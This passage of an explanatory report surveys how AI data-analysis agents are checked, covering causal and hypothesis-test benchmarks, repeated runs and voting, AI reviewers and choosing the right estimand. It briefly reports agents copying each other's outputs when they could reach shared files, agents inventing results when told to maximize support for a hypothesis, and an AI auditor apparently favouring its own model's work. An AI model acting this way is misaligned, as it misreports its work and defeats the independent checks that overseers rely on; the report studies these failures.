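Nobody can write an approved answer to the manager's question about the discount. The team can instead test the agent on invented data in which it chose the discount's effect. Suppose the code adds exactly €3 to everyone's spending, and keen shoppers are more likely to use it:

| Invented customers | Number | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| Keen, used the code | 4,000 | €63 |
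| Keen, didn't use it | 1,000 | €60 |
| Occasional, used the code | 1,000 | €33 |
| Occasional, didn't use it | 4,000 | €30 |

People who used the code spent €57 on average, and the others spent €36. An agent that compared only these averages would report an effect of €21. The correct effect is €3, which an agent would find by comparing users of the code with non-users separately among keen shoppers and occasional shoppers.

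*CausalVerify*, the September 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses invented data in this way. To pass its four layers in the retailer example, the AI would have to choose to compare similar customers (method), state who counts as similar and over what period (design), write a script that runs (code), and get €3 (estimate).

In the simpler of the benchmark's two main tests, seven models each wrote 100 scripts, one for each invented dataset. Of the 700 scripts, 426 ran without an error, and 66 of those (15.5%) failed verification, 40 because their estimate was too far from the reference and 26 because they gave no usable estimate. The tolerance was generous. An estimate passed if it was within 50% of the reference, so for a true effect of €3 the benchmark would accept anything from €1.50 to €4.50. With a tolerance of 10%, 27.2% of the scripts that ran would have failed.

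It was hard to tell from the models' written conclusions which estimates were wrong. In a simple keyword check, the text stated the right direction for the effect in 68% of correct analyses and 60% of incorrect ones.

In an earlier trial with four tasks and nine models, two models gave the same wrong estimate on one task. The task called for a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it, such as customers who narrowly qualified for a discount and customers who narrowly missed it. All nine models' scripts ran, but GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, from different companies, both estimated an effect of 5.075, while the reference was 1.428. Both had set up the calculation so that it used only about 21 effective observations. Their agreement could have reassured a reviewer who had no reference, but agreement between models is weaker evidence than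 it looks when they share a mistake.

The benchmark's other main test uses 23 published studies. A model reads a description of the study and commits to a design, then writes code for an invented dataset with the same structure. The standard is much stricter, because both the estimate and its margin of error must be close to the reference. Supplying the reference design and its conventions raised the success rate on this test from 15.0% to 51.5%.

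The remaining failures reflect statistical judgment less than that figure suggests, because each model had one attempt and couldn't read an error message and try again, as a working agent would. When a model's code ran under both designs, the success rate rose from 35.9% with its own design to 98.5% with the reference design. Zhang and colleagues also tried a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on six of the studies. It succeeded in every run with the reference design, but with its own designs it succeeded on only three of the five studies they could score. This suggests the design is now the harder part, although six studies are too few to be sure.

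The answer key is also open to some doubt, because Claude models drafted the reference designs and Claude models did best when given them. Without the two Claude models, the success rate still rose from 9.3% to 39.4% when models received the designs. But on the two newest studies, which the researchers built under stricter rules, the whole improvement came from the Claude models. These models may be stronger, or they may share tendencies with the models that drafted the designs.

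Models also often fail to fix an analysis after being told that it is wrong. When the researchers told three models that their scripts had failed and allowed one revision, the models fixed 33% of the scripts that hadn't run and 22% of those that had run but failed verification. Most of the successful revisions kept the same type of statistical procedure and corrected something in the code.

### Hypothesis tests

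Many studies end with a yes-or-no decision about whether an effect exists. That decision is usually based on a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduced P-Bench, a set of 425 hypothesis tests from economics, biology and medicine. The agent gets a question, a dataset and a description of the data, and has to choose the statistical test itself. The correct answers come from logged runs of the original analyses, and experts reviewed every task.

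One test question is whether tumors with more mutations also differ in purity, meaning the share of the sample that consists of cancer cells. A few extreme data points make the relationship look strong. GPT-5.4 noticed these outliers but still fitted a straight line through all the data and reported a highly significant association. A Spearman test found no significant association. It compares the ranks of the values instead of their sizes, so a few extreme points can't dominate it. The agent's code ran correctly, and its p-value was correct for the test it had chosen.

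Miao and colleagues scored each agent on its decision alone, and then on whether its p-value was also close to the reference. If the correct p-value is 0.04, for example, the stricter standard accepts anything from about 0.011 to 0.05. The hard tasks require more careful modeling or contain problems that the researchers added to the data. These are the average scores for a single attempt:

| Model | Easy, decision | Easy, decision and p-value | Hard, decision | Hard, decision and p-value |
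|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1 14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

Tossing a coin would give the right decision half the time, so GPT-5.4's 58.3% on hard tasks is a poor result. The stricter scores may be somewhat too harsh, because the benchmark compares each answer with a single p-value even though Miao and colleagues acknowledge that more than one procedure can be defensible for the same task.

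Tasks with known answers can also improve a model. To train Fisher-R1, researchers had a language model write simulations that each generated a dataset and ran the appropriate test on it, which gave them 8,642 such tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 Coder on example solutions to some of these tasks, then rewarded it for getting close to the right p-value. The resulting model roughly matched GPT-5.4, a proprietary frontier model. Fisher-R1's training data included none of the tasks in P-Bench.

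Much of the improvement came from finishing more tasks. In a comparison using the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version, training reduced the number of tasks that failed for operational reasons from 185 to 36, and the number that failed because the model chose the wrong method from 50 to 29. The researchers found no remaining case in which the trained model set up the right analysis but miscalculated the p-value. Its errors mostly came from how it specified the analysis or handled bad data. On tasks with deliberately damaged data, it still met the stricter standard only 23% of the time.

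P-Bench covers one hypothesis at a time, with a fixed threshold of 0.05. It doesn't test whether an agent corrects for trying many hypotheses, or whether an effect is large enough to matter. Both benchmarks also start with a question already chosen, so they don't test whether an agent would have chosen a sensible one.

Neither benchmark has scores for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, all of which were part of the Argo-Bench study. In *CausalVerify*, the newest Claude models are Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and the only Gemini model is 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested only in the six-study trial. P-Bench has no scores for any Claude or Gemini model, and its newest OpenAI model is GPT-5.4. Newer models would probably do better on both benchmarks, but by an unknown amount. A company that wants to know how its own agent handles confounding or outliers can test it on a few invented datasets,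 like the one with the €3 discount, without waiting for new scores.

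## Repeating the analysis and adding AI reviewers

A golden set can't hold the answer to a question nobody has asked before, such as whether the retailer's discount worked, but a reviewer can still have the agent repeat the analysis. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can lead to a different query on the next run. Self-consistency is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. If four of five runs report €48 per customer, self-consistency is 80%.

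The technique dates from a 2023 paper by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, who sought more accurate answers by having a model solve each problem several times and keeping the most common answer. According to *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), people began using agreement to judge how far to trust an answer only later. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes text-to-SQL systems in commercial use that run each question several times for this purpose and may ask the user to clarify when the runs disagree.

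### Voting on an answer

Two database queries can look different and return the same result, so systems that choose an answer by vote usually compare results. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), a model writes 16 queries for one question. Software runs them all, discards those that fail or return no rows, groups the rest by result, and takes the answer from the largest group. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* rates matching results as the most reliable measure of agreement, but running every query takes time and money.

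Discarding empty results is risky when the right answer may be "none". If the retailer asks which orders have no customer, for example, the answer should be none. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) found that answers based on an empty result were right less than 7% of the time on the BIRD benchmark, but 73% of the time on Spider.

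Voting works best when the runs make different mistakes. Suppose each run is right 80% of the time and the runs err independently. The chance that at least three of five are right is the sum of the chances for exactly three, four and five:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

If no two wrong runs ever gave the same answer, the correct answer would be the most common whenever at least two runs reached it, and choosing the most common answer would be right 99% of the time.

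Now suppose every run makes the same mistake on 15% of questions, such as dividing by the number of customers who ordered when the manager means all customers. If a single run is still right 80% of the time overall, it is right 0.80 / 0.85 = 94% of the time on the other 85% of questions. Voting fixes nearly all the mistakes on those questions, but none on the 15% where every run makes the same mistake.

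| | Independent mistakes | Same misreading on 15% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| One run is right | 80% | 80% |
| The majority of five is right | 94% | 85% |
| All five runs agree | 33% | 78% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 0.1% at most | 19% |

In the second column, the runs agree more than twice as often, but about one unanimous answer in five is wrong. The majority of 25 independent runs would be right more than 99.9% of the time, but with the shared misreading it could never be right more than 85% of the time, however many runs there were.

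A reviewer who sees five matching numbers can't tell which column applies. The answer depends on how often a model's mistakes coincide, and researchers have mostly measured that on exam questions.

### Agreement on exam questions

Ding's July 2026 audit covers 265,000 answers. In it, 53 people ran models 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The correlation between how much the answers agreed and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

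GPT-4.1 did worst. At least 80% of its runs agreed in 77% of the GPQA results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 is old by the standards of late 2026, but Ding's smaller check on Claude models shows a similar pattern in a newer one. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with itself less often and was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions.

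Voting can reduce accuracy. If a model picks the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60%, a vote among five runs gets it right only 32% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared single answers with votes among 64 answers on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of questions for one small model and 66% for another. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for the first model and from 27% to 31% for the second, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger.

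Runs can agree on a wrong answer without influencing each other. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated which wrong answers a model tended to give on each question, then simulated independent runs with those tendencies. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. For five open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of that agreement. So even if a reviewer starts every run from scratch, the model has the same tendencies in each one.

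Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this makes their mistakes more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models while keeping everything else about them the same. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

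Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which a vote could be in doubt fell by a factor of 2.7, and on that same mathematics set, voting corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors with or without reasoning. The title's warning is therefore about what agreement means when the model is wrong, and is no reason to turn reasoning off. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

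### From exams to databases

The percentages from these studies don't transfer directly to data analysis. GPQA questions are hard by design, and with four options, wrong answers often coincide. Some of the agreement also comes from the order of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the sample was only 48 questions. A revenue figure isn't chosen from a short list, so two runs that both report €48.37 probably did the same calculation or an equivalent one. Agreement to the cent is therefore good evidence against a random slip.

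The shared misreading also occurs in data analysis, where it has more ways to arise. Every run reads the same tables and definitions. In an example from Venkat and Anjali, someone asks how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A reasonable query counts the rows whose location column names the state and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in that column years ago and the state now appears only in the site's code. A model that doesn't know this could return 2 on every run.

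Venkat and Anjali also measured agreement directly by having GPT-5.1 answer each benchmark question five times. The table shows how many of the five runs gave the same result as the answer the user would see, counting the run that produced that answer.

| Runs with the same result | BIRD answers that were wrong | Spider answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 107 of 1,077 (9.9%) | 40 of 889 (4.5%) |
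| 3 | 35 of 130 (27%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| 2 or fewer | 107 of 217 (49%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |

Agreement between runs is more useful here than in the exam studies. An answer that few other runs reproduce is wrong nearly half the time, so a company has good reason to hold it back. But four or five runs agreed on 43% of the wrong answers on BIRD and 55% of those on Spider. Holding back every answer on which fewer than four runs agreed would also have withheld 205 correct BIRD answers.

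For these counts, another language model judged whether each answer was right, because the benchmarks' own comparison rejects answers that differ only in form. People checked only ten of its judgments and agreed with all ten. Venkat and Anjali work for the company whose system they tested, though many of their results are unfavorable to it.

Five runs use about five times as many tokens as one. In this test, running them in parallel kept the typical wait on BIRD to about 18 seconds. In Ding's data, stopping as soon as the runs reached a consensus cut the number of runs by 60% without increasing errors.

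### Getting more from a second run

Five runs of the retailer's agent use the same model, instructions and tables. An analyst can test whether the answer depended on one of these by changing it and running the agent again.

The easiest thing to change when repeating an analysis is the model. Venkat and Anjali had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each Spider question once and compared its results with GPT-5.1's. The results differed on 28% of questions. GPT-5.1 was right on 81% of those questions and 93% overall, which implies it was right about 97% of the time when the results matched. One run of a different model added information that four more runs of the same model hadn't.

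Models from different companies still make some of the same mistakes, as with the two that gave the same wrong estimate for a discount-style cutoff. In Ding's check, there were 15 science questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got wrong. They chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected from each model's separate habits. Some of those questions may have faulty answer keys. Zhang, Tang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

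A second source, such as the payment provider's statement, can expose errors that switching models wouldn't. A second method is most useful for causal questions. One agent could compare customers who used the discount code with similar customers who didn't, which assumes the two groups would otherwise have spent the same. Another could compare each customer's spending before and during the discount, which assumes nothing else changed, such as the start of the holiday season. If the agents report effects of €3 and €3.20, the result would be wrong only if both assumptions failed by about the same amount. If they report €3 and €12, at least one assumption is wrong, and the manager shouldn't rely on either figure yet.

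To write its code independently, the second agent should get the question and the agreed definitions, but not the first agent's query or result. Software has to enforce this. In trial runs for *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), agents that could reach each other's files found and copied each other's outputs, so the researchers put each agent in an isolated container.

When two runs disagree, the reviewer can compare their intermediate tables to find the first step where they differ, which is often an early one. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) made 480 attempts at one task with six models. The task was to combine 12 years of government appointment records from New Brunswick, count how often departments reappointed people, and test whether the rate depended on the number of appointments.

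Even with the same model, prompt and settings, the estimates fell into separate clusters. The differences came mostly from data preparation, including how the code sorted records, which of two tied records it treated as first, and how it handled missing department names. Most runs found no clear relationship, but a few could have led a reader to report one. Setting the model's randomness to zero didn't make the results identical. Cui and Alexander recommend several independent runs with models from at least two providers.

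Their instructions were about as detailed as a manager's request to a junior analyst and didn't say how to break ties, so many of these differences weren't mistakes. A company that finds such a gap can add a rule to its definitions, and later runs should then agree because they follow the same rule.

### Nearly 5,000 AI analysts

Some disagreement remains even when the instructions fix the quantity to estimate. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents three datasets, each with a hypothesis and a precise definition of the number to report. The agents had to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely. The agents chose how to clean the data, which other factors to adjust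 for and which statistical model to use.

The researchers used four models, two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family, and five sets of instructions, which they call personas. A separate AI auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of each analysis, scored it on 13 criteria and decided whether it was valid. Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 (67%) passed. The others had faults such as invented results, estimates of the wrong quantity or no margin of error.

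| What the agent's instructions added | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral) | 23% |
| The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| The hypothesis is probably true | 22% |
| Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Maximize the support, no matter how | 57% |

The analyses that passed still disagreed, and those of the television news data found effects in both directions. The agents' instructions also changed their conclusions. When agents were told to maximize support for the hypothesis instead of being given a skeptical persona, the share of runs in which they judged it supported rose by 34 percentage points in the television data and 66 points in the programming data, with soccer in between. Removing the rejected runs narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

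Telling an agent that the hypothesis was probably true or probably false made only a modest difference. Most of the shift came from instructions to search for support. The retailer's manager would therefore do little harm by telling the agent that they believe the discount worked. Asking it to "find evidence that the discount worked" would be riskier, and so would asking again after each disappointing answer. Bertran and colleagues want anyone who publishes an AI-made analysis to disclose the exact prompts. For a company, this means the log used to trace a number should include the whole conversation.

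The auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, so its verdicts aren't an independent standard. Under neutral instructions, it rejected 5% of the runs by its own model and 19–29% of those by the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been the best analyst, or the auditor may have favored analyses done the way it would have done them. In fewer than 1% of runs, the analysis reported the opposite of what its estimate showed, and the auditor didn't reliably catch this. The researchers fixed those cases with a simple program that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis.

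### Mistakes and defensible choices

Human researchers disagree in the same way. When 29 teams analyzed the soccer data for a 2018 study, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. No calculation was obviously correct, because the analysis involved many small decisions that a competent analyst could make in more than one way.

Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude agents measure, among other things, how trading volume in a large stock-market fund changed from 2015 to 2024. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6% a year. Both groups were right about what they measured. The choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95% of the variation in the agents' answers about volume.

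A vote among these agents would have reported one figure and hidden the other, and the result would have depended on which models took part. About 40% of the Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of the 35 agents running on OpenAI's models when the researchers repeated the test. For another question, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one family of measures, while every agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 chose a different one.

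The agents also missed options that people use. All 150 fitted a trend line through the data, while 58% of the human teams in an earlier study of similar questions had calculated relative changes instead. The wording of the agents' instructions may partly explain this, but a range of AI estimates can still be narrower than the range of reasonable answers.

After receiving written reviews from other AI agents, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. The researchers then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Estimates within some groups of measures moved much closer together, mostly through imitation. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If agents can read each other's conclusions before they finish, their agreement is weak evidence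 about the data.

### Reporting the whole range

If several analyses are defensible, the reviewer can ask for all of them. Suppose the retailer's agent can define customers in two ways, assign refunds to the month of the order or the month of the refund, and choose among three comparison groups. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions of the analysis, and the agent could report them like this:

| Customers counted | Versions in which revenue per customer rose |
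|---|---|
| Everyone registered | 6 of 6 |
| Only those who ordered | 2 of 6 |

Whether revenue per customer rose or fell depends mainly on who counts as a customer and less on how refunds are treated. The manager can see this in the table, but a single run would have shown only a rise or only a fall. The company can settle the definition of a customer before it argues about the discount.

The total of eight out of 12 depends on which versions someone thought to include, and adding three near-copies of one version would change it, so it is not a 67% probability that the discount worked. Gao and Xiao note the same limits in their own measure, which counts every version once and can't count a version that no agent proposed.

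One system uses AI agents to test whether published findings hold up under other valid analysis choices. One agent lists the choices an analysis could have made, and a second judges which are valid before anyone has seen a result. A third writes the code that runs the valid combinations, and a fourth reviews that code. For ten papers from a management journal, the system reproduced the original estimates and then ran 1,755 alternatives. Some main findings held up in most of their alternatives, including one that held up in 78%, while two papers' findings held up in none. The test was strict, since an alternative had to give an effect in the same direction as the original and be statistically significant by a method the validating agent had chosen.

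For one paper, the finding survived in 58% of the versions of the analysis that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used another valid definition. A reader can't learn this from the original estimate, however accurate it is. The system cost between $28 and $96 per paper, so a company could afford it for an important decision, but not for every question an employee asks.

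Judging each choice separately also makes the range easier to review. An auditor like the one Bertran and colleagues used passes or fails a whole analysis. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) argues that the person responsible may also want to know which individual choices are problematic and how often they recur. If 40 of 100 runs drop refunded orders entirely, that person can judge the choice once for all 40 runs.

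A written specification should narrow the range of estimates. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw a reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the details the team hadn't written down made little difference. The retailer could test its metric definition this way, and a wide spread would show that the definition leaves out something important.

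### AI reviewers of a single answer

Running an analysis many times is expensive, so companies also have a second agent review the first one's answer. Anthropic tells its reviewer to challenge every assumption behind a draft answer before the user sees it. This raised accuracy on the company's test questions by 6%, but it used 32% more tokens and made the wait 72% longer. Anthropic then tried a cheaper model as the reviewer to reduce the delay, but most of the accuracy gain disappeared and the answers didn't arrive noticeably sooner.

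In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) compared reviewers with repeated runs on database questions. The test measures how often a score ranks a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Score | Ranks the correct query higher |
|---|---|
| Whether the query runs and returns rows | 50% |
| Agreement among eight queries | 61–68% |
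| One AI reviewer | 72–78% |
| Reviewers from OpenAI and Anthropic combined | 82% |

The check in the first row is no better than guessing because wrong queries usually run too. Combining reviewers from two companies helped because they made different errors. A weak reviewer was less useful when a stronger model wrote the queries. When GPT-4o mini reviewed queries by the more capable GPT-4.1 mini, its score fell from 72% to 68%.

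Asking a model to correct its own work helped little. After one round of self-review, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 45% to 47%, and its confidence was at least 90% for 99% of the revised queries. All the models Richardson tested are well behind those of late 2026, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the scores.

Venkat and Anjali's results with GPT-5.1 are less favorable to reviewers. Their system had a smaller model list everything wrong with an answer, and these objections predicted correctness less well than agreement did. The reviewer often objected to unsupported remarks around a correct number. For example, it might say that one count doesn't show that something "appears frequently". Such remarks are a fault in what the user reads, but they reveal little about whether the number is correct. A reviewer that was asked only how likely the answer was to be right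 did better, and averaging its estimate with agreement beat agreement alone on both benchmarks. However, GPT-5.1 was grading its own answers in that test, and the improvement was smaller under the benchmarks' stricter scoring.

A company that tests its reviewer with deliberate mistakes may also overestimate it. When Venkat and Anjali planted errors such as a wrong time window or a wrong total, their system withheld 70–90% of the affected answers. It withheld only 44% of the model's own wrong answers on BIRD.

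### Blind spots that author and reviewer share

Like any other check, an AI reviewer needs something to check the work against. In Gao and Xiao's system, the agent that reviewed the code could check whether it followed a written list of valid choices. The agent found five faults serious enough to invalidate results, including a procedure labeled as a randomization test that wasn't a valid one. The researchers read the code themselves later. In their earlier experiment, AI reviewers had no such list and no agreed way to choose between dollars and shares, so their comments did not push the agents in any particular direction.

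If the author and the reviewer use the same model, they may misread a question in the same way. Suppose the retailer's agent takes "customers" to mean people who ordered. A reviewer running on the same model may accept a query that counts those people. A different model might flag the query, but only the company's definition can show which reading is official. Richardson found that showing a reviewer the database's structure barely changed its judgments, while adding the benchmark's notes on how terms are defined and calculated improved the score from 69% to 72%.

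The retailer can reduce the overlap by using a model from another company, giving it the agreed definitions and the original question, and withholding the first agent's explanation until the reviewer has produced its own assessment. The reviewer should also be able to run queries, like the reviewer that searched benchmark answer keys for errors.

None of these checks helps if the agents don't have access to the missing fact. Five runs, a second model and a skeptical reviewer could all have confirmed the retailer's inflated April revenue, because each would have read the same faulty table. Anthropic, which uses nearly all the checks described so far, says it still has no robust solution for plausible but wrong answers, and it requires a person to approve anything that goes to its leadership.

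## Judging whether the right question was asked

The retailer's agent could report a number that passes every check described so far but still misleads the manager because someone asked the wrong question. The number could follow the official definition, come from tables that reconcile with the accounts and stay the same on every run, but none of those checks tests whether the question was right.

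In statistics, an error of the third kind is "giving the right answer to the wrong problem" (Kimball, 1957, *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*). The first two kinds are detecting an effect that doesn't exist and missing one that does.

In one of Kimball's cases, an engineer studying corrosion brought a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes. He explained that his method couldn't detect particles below a certain size, and asked how to estimate the average and spread without them. The statistician was busy and handed him a paper on that problem. But the engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and recorded what percentage were larger than each size on the list. The sizes depended only on when he took his measurements, so they weren't a sample of particles, and the percentages were the real data. The engineer went back to the statistician only because one of his calculations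 gave a value far outside the range of a table in the paper.

Kimball blames poor communication. Researchers leave out background because they doubt the statistician will follow it or don't want to take up too much time, and statisticians don't ask enough questions. He points out that people only hear about the errors that someone corrected, so nobody knows how many are made.

### Proxies, estimands and decisions

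A proxy is a measured quantity that an analyst uses in place of the one that matters. The retailer's agent might report revenue because it is in the orders table, even though the retailer cares about profit. If the two move in different directions, revenue is a poor proxy.

An analysis can also have a good metric but an estimand that doesn't answer the question, as when the manager asks what the discount caused and the agent compares customers who used the code with customers who didn't. Or the agent can answer the manager's question correctly, but the question doesn't fit the decision. If the manager is choosing between this discount and a cheaper one, knowing whether this one raised spending isn't enough.

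Even a simple average can depend on a choice of question. Hand (1994), in *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, imagines two researchers comparing two types of car. One car of the first type travels 1 mile per gallon and the other travels 4, while both cars of the second type travel 2. An English researcher averages miles per gallon, gets 2.5 for the first type and 2 for the second, and prefers the first. A French researcher averages gallons per mile, gets 0.625 and 0.5, and prefers the second because it uses less fuel. Both calculations are correct. Hand suggests that the French one is more useful when drivers have a fixed distance to cover, as they usually do, but that argument relies on knowing how people use cars.

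### Stating the estimand

*The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics textbook, points out that a dataset doesn't determine the estimand. An analyst can use the same records to describe customers, predict what they will spend or estimate what a discount does to them, so someone has to choose which to do. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) argues that researchers should state that choice precisely, because doing so clarifies how the evidence bears on the question and lets them consider questions and methods they might otherwise overlook.

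Hand uses a trial of two antibiotics for stomach ulcers to show how much the choice of question can matter. Among the patients who stayed in the trial, 11 of 18 recovered on the first drug (61%) and 13 of 15 on the second (87%). But 11 patients in each group had dropped out because of side effects. Counting them as failures lowers the recovery rates to 38% and 50%, and the gap between the drugs from 26 percentage points to 12. The first comparison shows how well the drugs work in people who can tolerate them, while the second is closer to what a doctor needs when choosing a prescription.

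The retailer has a similar choice, because it can send people a code but can't make them use it. If it is deciding whether to send more codes, the relevant estimand is the average effect of sending one, across everyone who gets it, including people who ignore it.

Drug companies have adopted a standard way to write this down. According to *The Estimand Framework and Causal Inference* (2024), the clinical-trial guideline ICH E9(R1) gives an estimand five parts:

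- **Population:** the people the result should apply to, such as everyone registered with the retailer.
- **Treatments:** the options to compare, such as sending a code or sending nothing.
- **Endpoint:** the outcome to measure for each person, such as spending after refunds over three months.
- **Summary measure:** the way to turn those outcomes into one number, such as the difference between two averages.
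- **Intercurrent events:** things that happen along the way and complicate the comparison, such as customers forwarding their codes to friends, with a rule for handling each.

A reviewer can also check whether the estimand changes partway through an analysis. *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables* (2025) gives rules for checking this in published studies that use instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects. The researchers use the rules to identify the effect a study's objective calls for, the effect its analysis estimates and the effect its conclusions describe. Studies rarely state all of these directly, so the researchers infer them from the text, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably write different rules. The retailer's reviewer could check the agent's reply the same way. If the manager asked about the effect of sending codes, the query compared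 people who used them with people who didn't, and the reply claims that "the discount works", then the question, the analysis and the conclusion don't match.

### The same table with two opposite answers

Suppose the retailer has records for 2,000 customers, half of whom received the code. The agent classifies each as a heavy or light buyer and calculates their average spending:

| | Received the code | Didn't receive it | Difference |
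|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy buyers | 800 customers, €130 | 200 customers, €140 | −€10 |
| Light buyers | 200 customers, €60 | 800 customers, €65 | −€5 |
| Everyone | 1,000 customers, €116 | 1,000 customers, €80 | +€36 |

Overall, recipients spent €36 more. But among both heavy and light buyers, those with the code spent less than those without it. Recipients spent more overall because 80% of them were heavy buyers, compared with 20% of the others. If both groups had an even mix of heavy and light buyers, recipients would average €95 and the others €102.50, a difference of −€7.50. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

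The right figure depends on how the customers came to be heavy or light buyers. The retailer may have classified them by last year's spending and then sent most of the codes to the heavy buyers. These customers would have spent more anyway, so the agent should adjust for buyer type. If nothing else influenced both who got a code and how much they spent, the code lowered spending by an average of €7.50 across all 2,000 customers.

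Even then, the manager has to say which customers the average should cover. The average effect was −€9 among customers who received the code, most of whom were heavy buyers, and would have been −€6 among those who didn't, most of whom were light buyers. The first figure shows whether the last campaign paid off, and the second is more relevant to deciding whether to send codes to the remaining customers.

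The other possibility is that the retailer sent the codes at random and classified customers by how often they ordered during the campaign. The code could then have turned light buyers into heavy ones. This table shows how 1,000 customers might have behaved with and without it:

| Customers | Without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Heavy, €140 | Heavy, €140 |
| 600 | Light, €66.67 | Heavy, €126.67 |
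| 200 | Light, €60 | Light, €60 |

Here, 600 people spent €60 more because of the code and nobody spent less, so the average effect is +€36. But the agent's original table would look the same. The average for heavy buyers falls from €140 to €130 because 600 newcomers joined the group, and the average for light buyers falls from €65 to €60 because higher-spending customers left it. Adjusting for buyer type would therefore make a successful discount look harmful.

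*Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) explains why people find such reversals so hard to believe. If an action raises the chance of an outcome in every group, it must also raise that chance overall, provided it doesn't change the groups' relative sizes. The same is true of averages. In the first story the code doesn't move people between groups, so it can't lower spending in both and raise it overall. In the second story it does move people, so a reversal is possible.

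Pearl shows that an agent can't safely adjust for a variable just because it was recorded before the discount. Suppose the retailer had earlier given "valued customer" status to anyone who subscribed to its newsletter or had a large household, then sent the discount code to newsletter subscribers. Large households spend more, while subscribing has no effect on spending. Among valued customers, everyone who didn't get the code has a large household, so the recipients look like low spenders by comparison. Adjusting for this status would therefore create a false effect, even though the status came before the discount.

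Adding more columns doesn't reliably help either. In Pearl's illustration, students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't. Adjusting for age reverses the result, and also adjusting for parents' income reverses it again. An analyst needs to know how the variables affect one another to choose which ones to adjust for.

For questions that aren't about cause and effect, both figures can be right. Hand describes a psychiatric hospital where the share of male patients fell from 46.4% to 46.2% between 1970 and 1975, but rose from 59.4% to 60.5% among patients under 65 and from 28.4% to 31.9% among older patients. Someone planning wards might need the overall share, while someone studying admissions at a given age might need the share for that age group. The retailer's manager has less choice between the figures, because sending the code either raises spending or lowers it.

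### Why more data wouldn't settle it

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove a general theorem about this problem. They distinguish three kinds of questions, which they associate with seeing, doing and imagining:

| Kind of question | The retailer's version |
|---|---|
| Seeing | How much do customers who received a code spend? |
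| Doing | How much would customers spend if the retailer sent everyone a code? |
| Imagining | Would a customer who used the code have bought the same things without it? |

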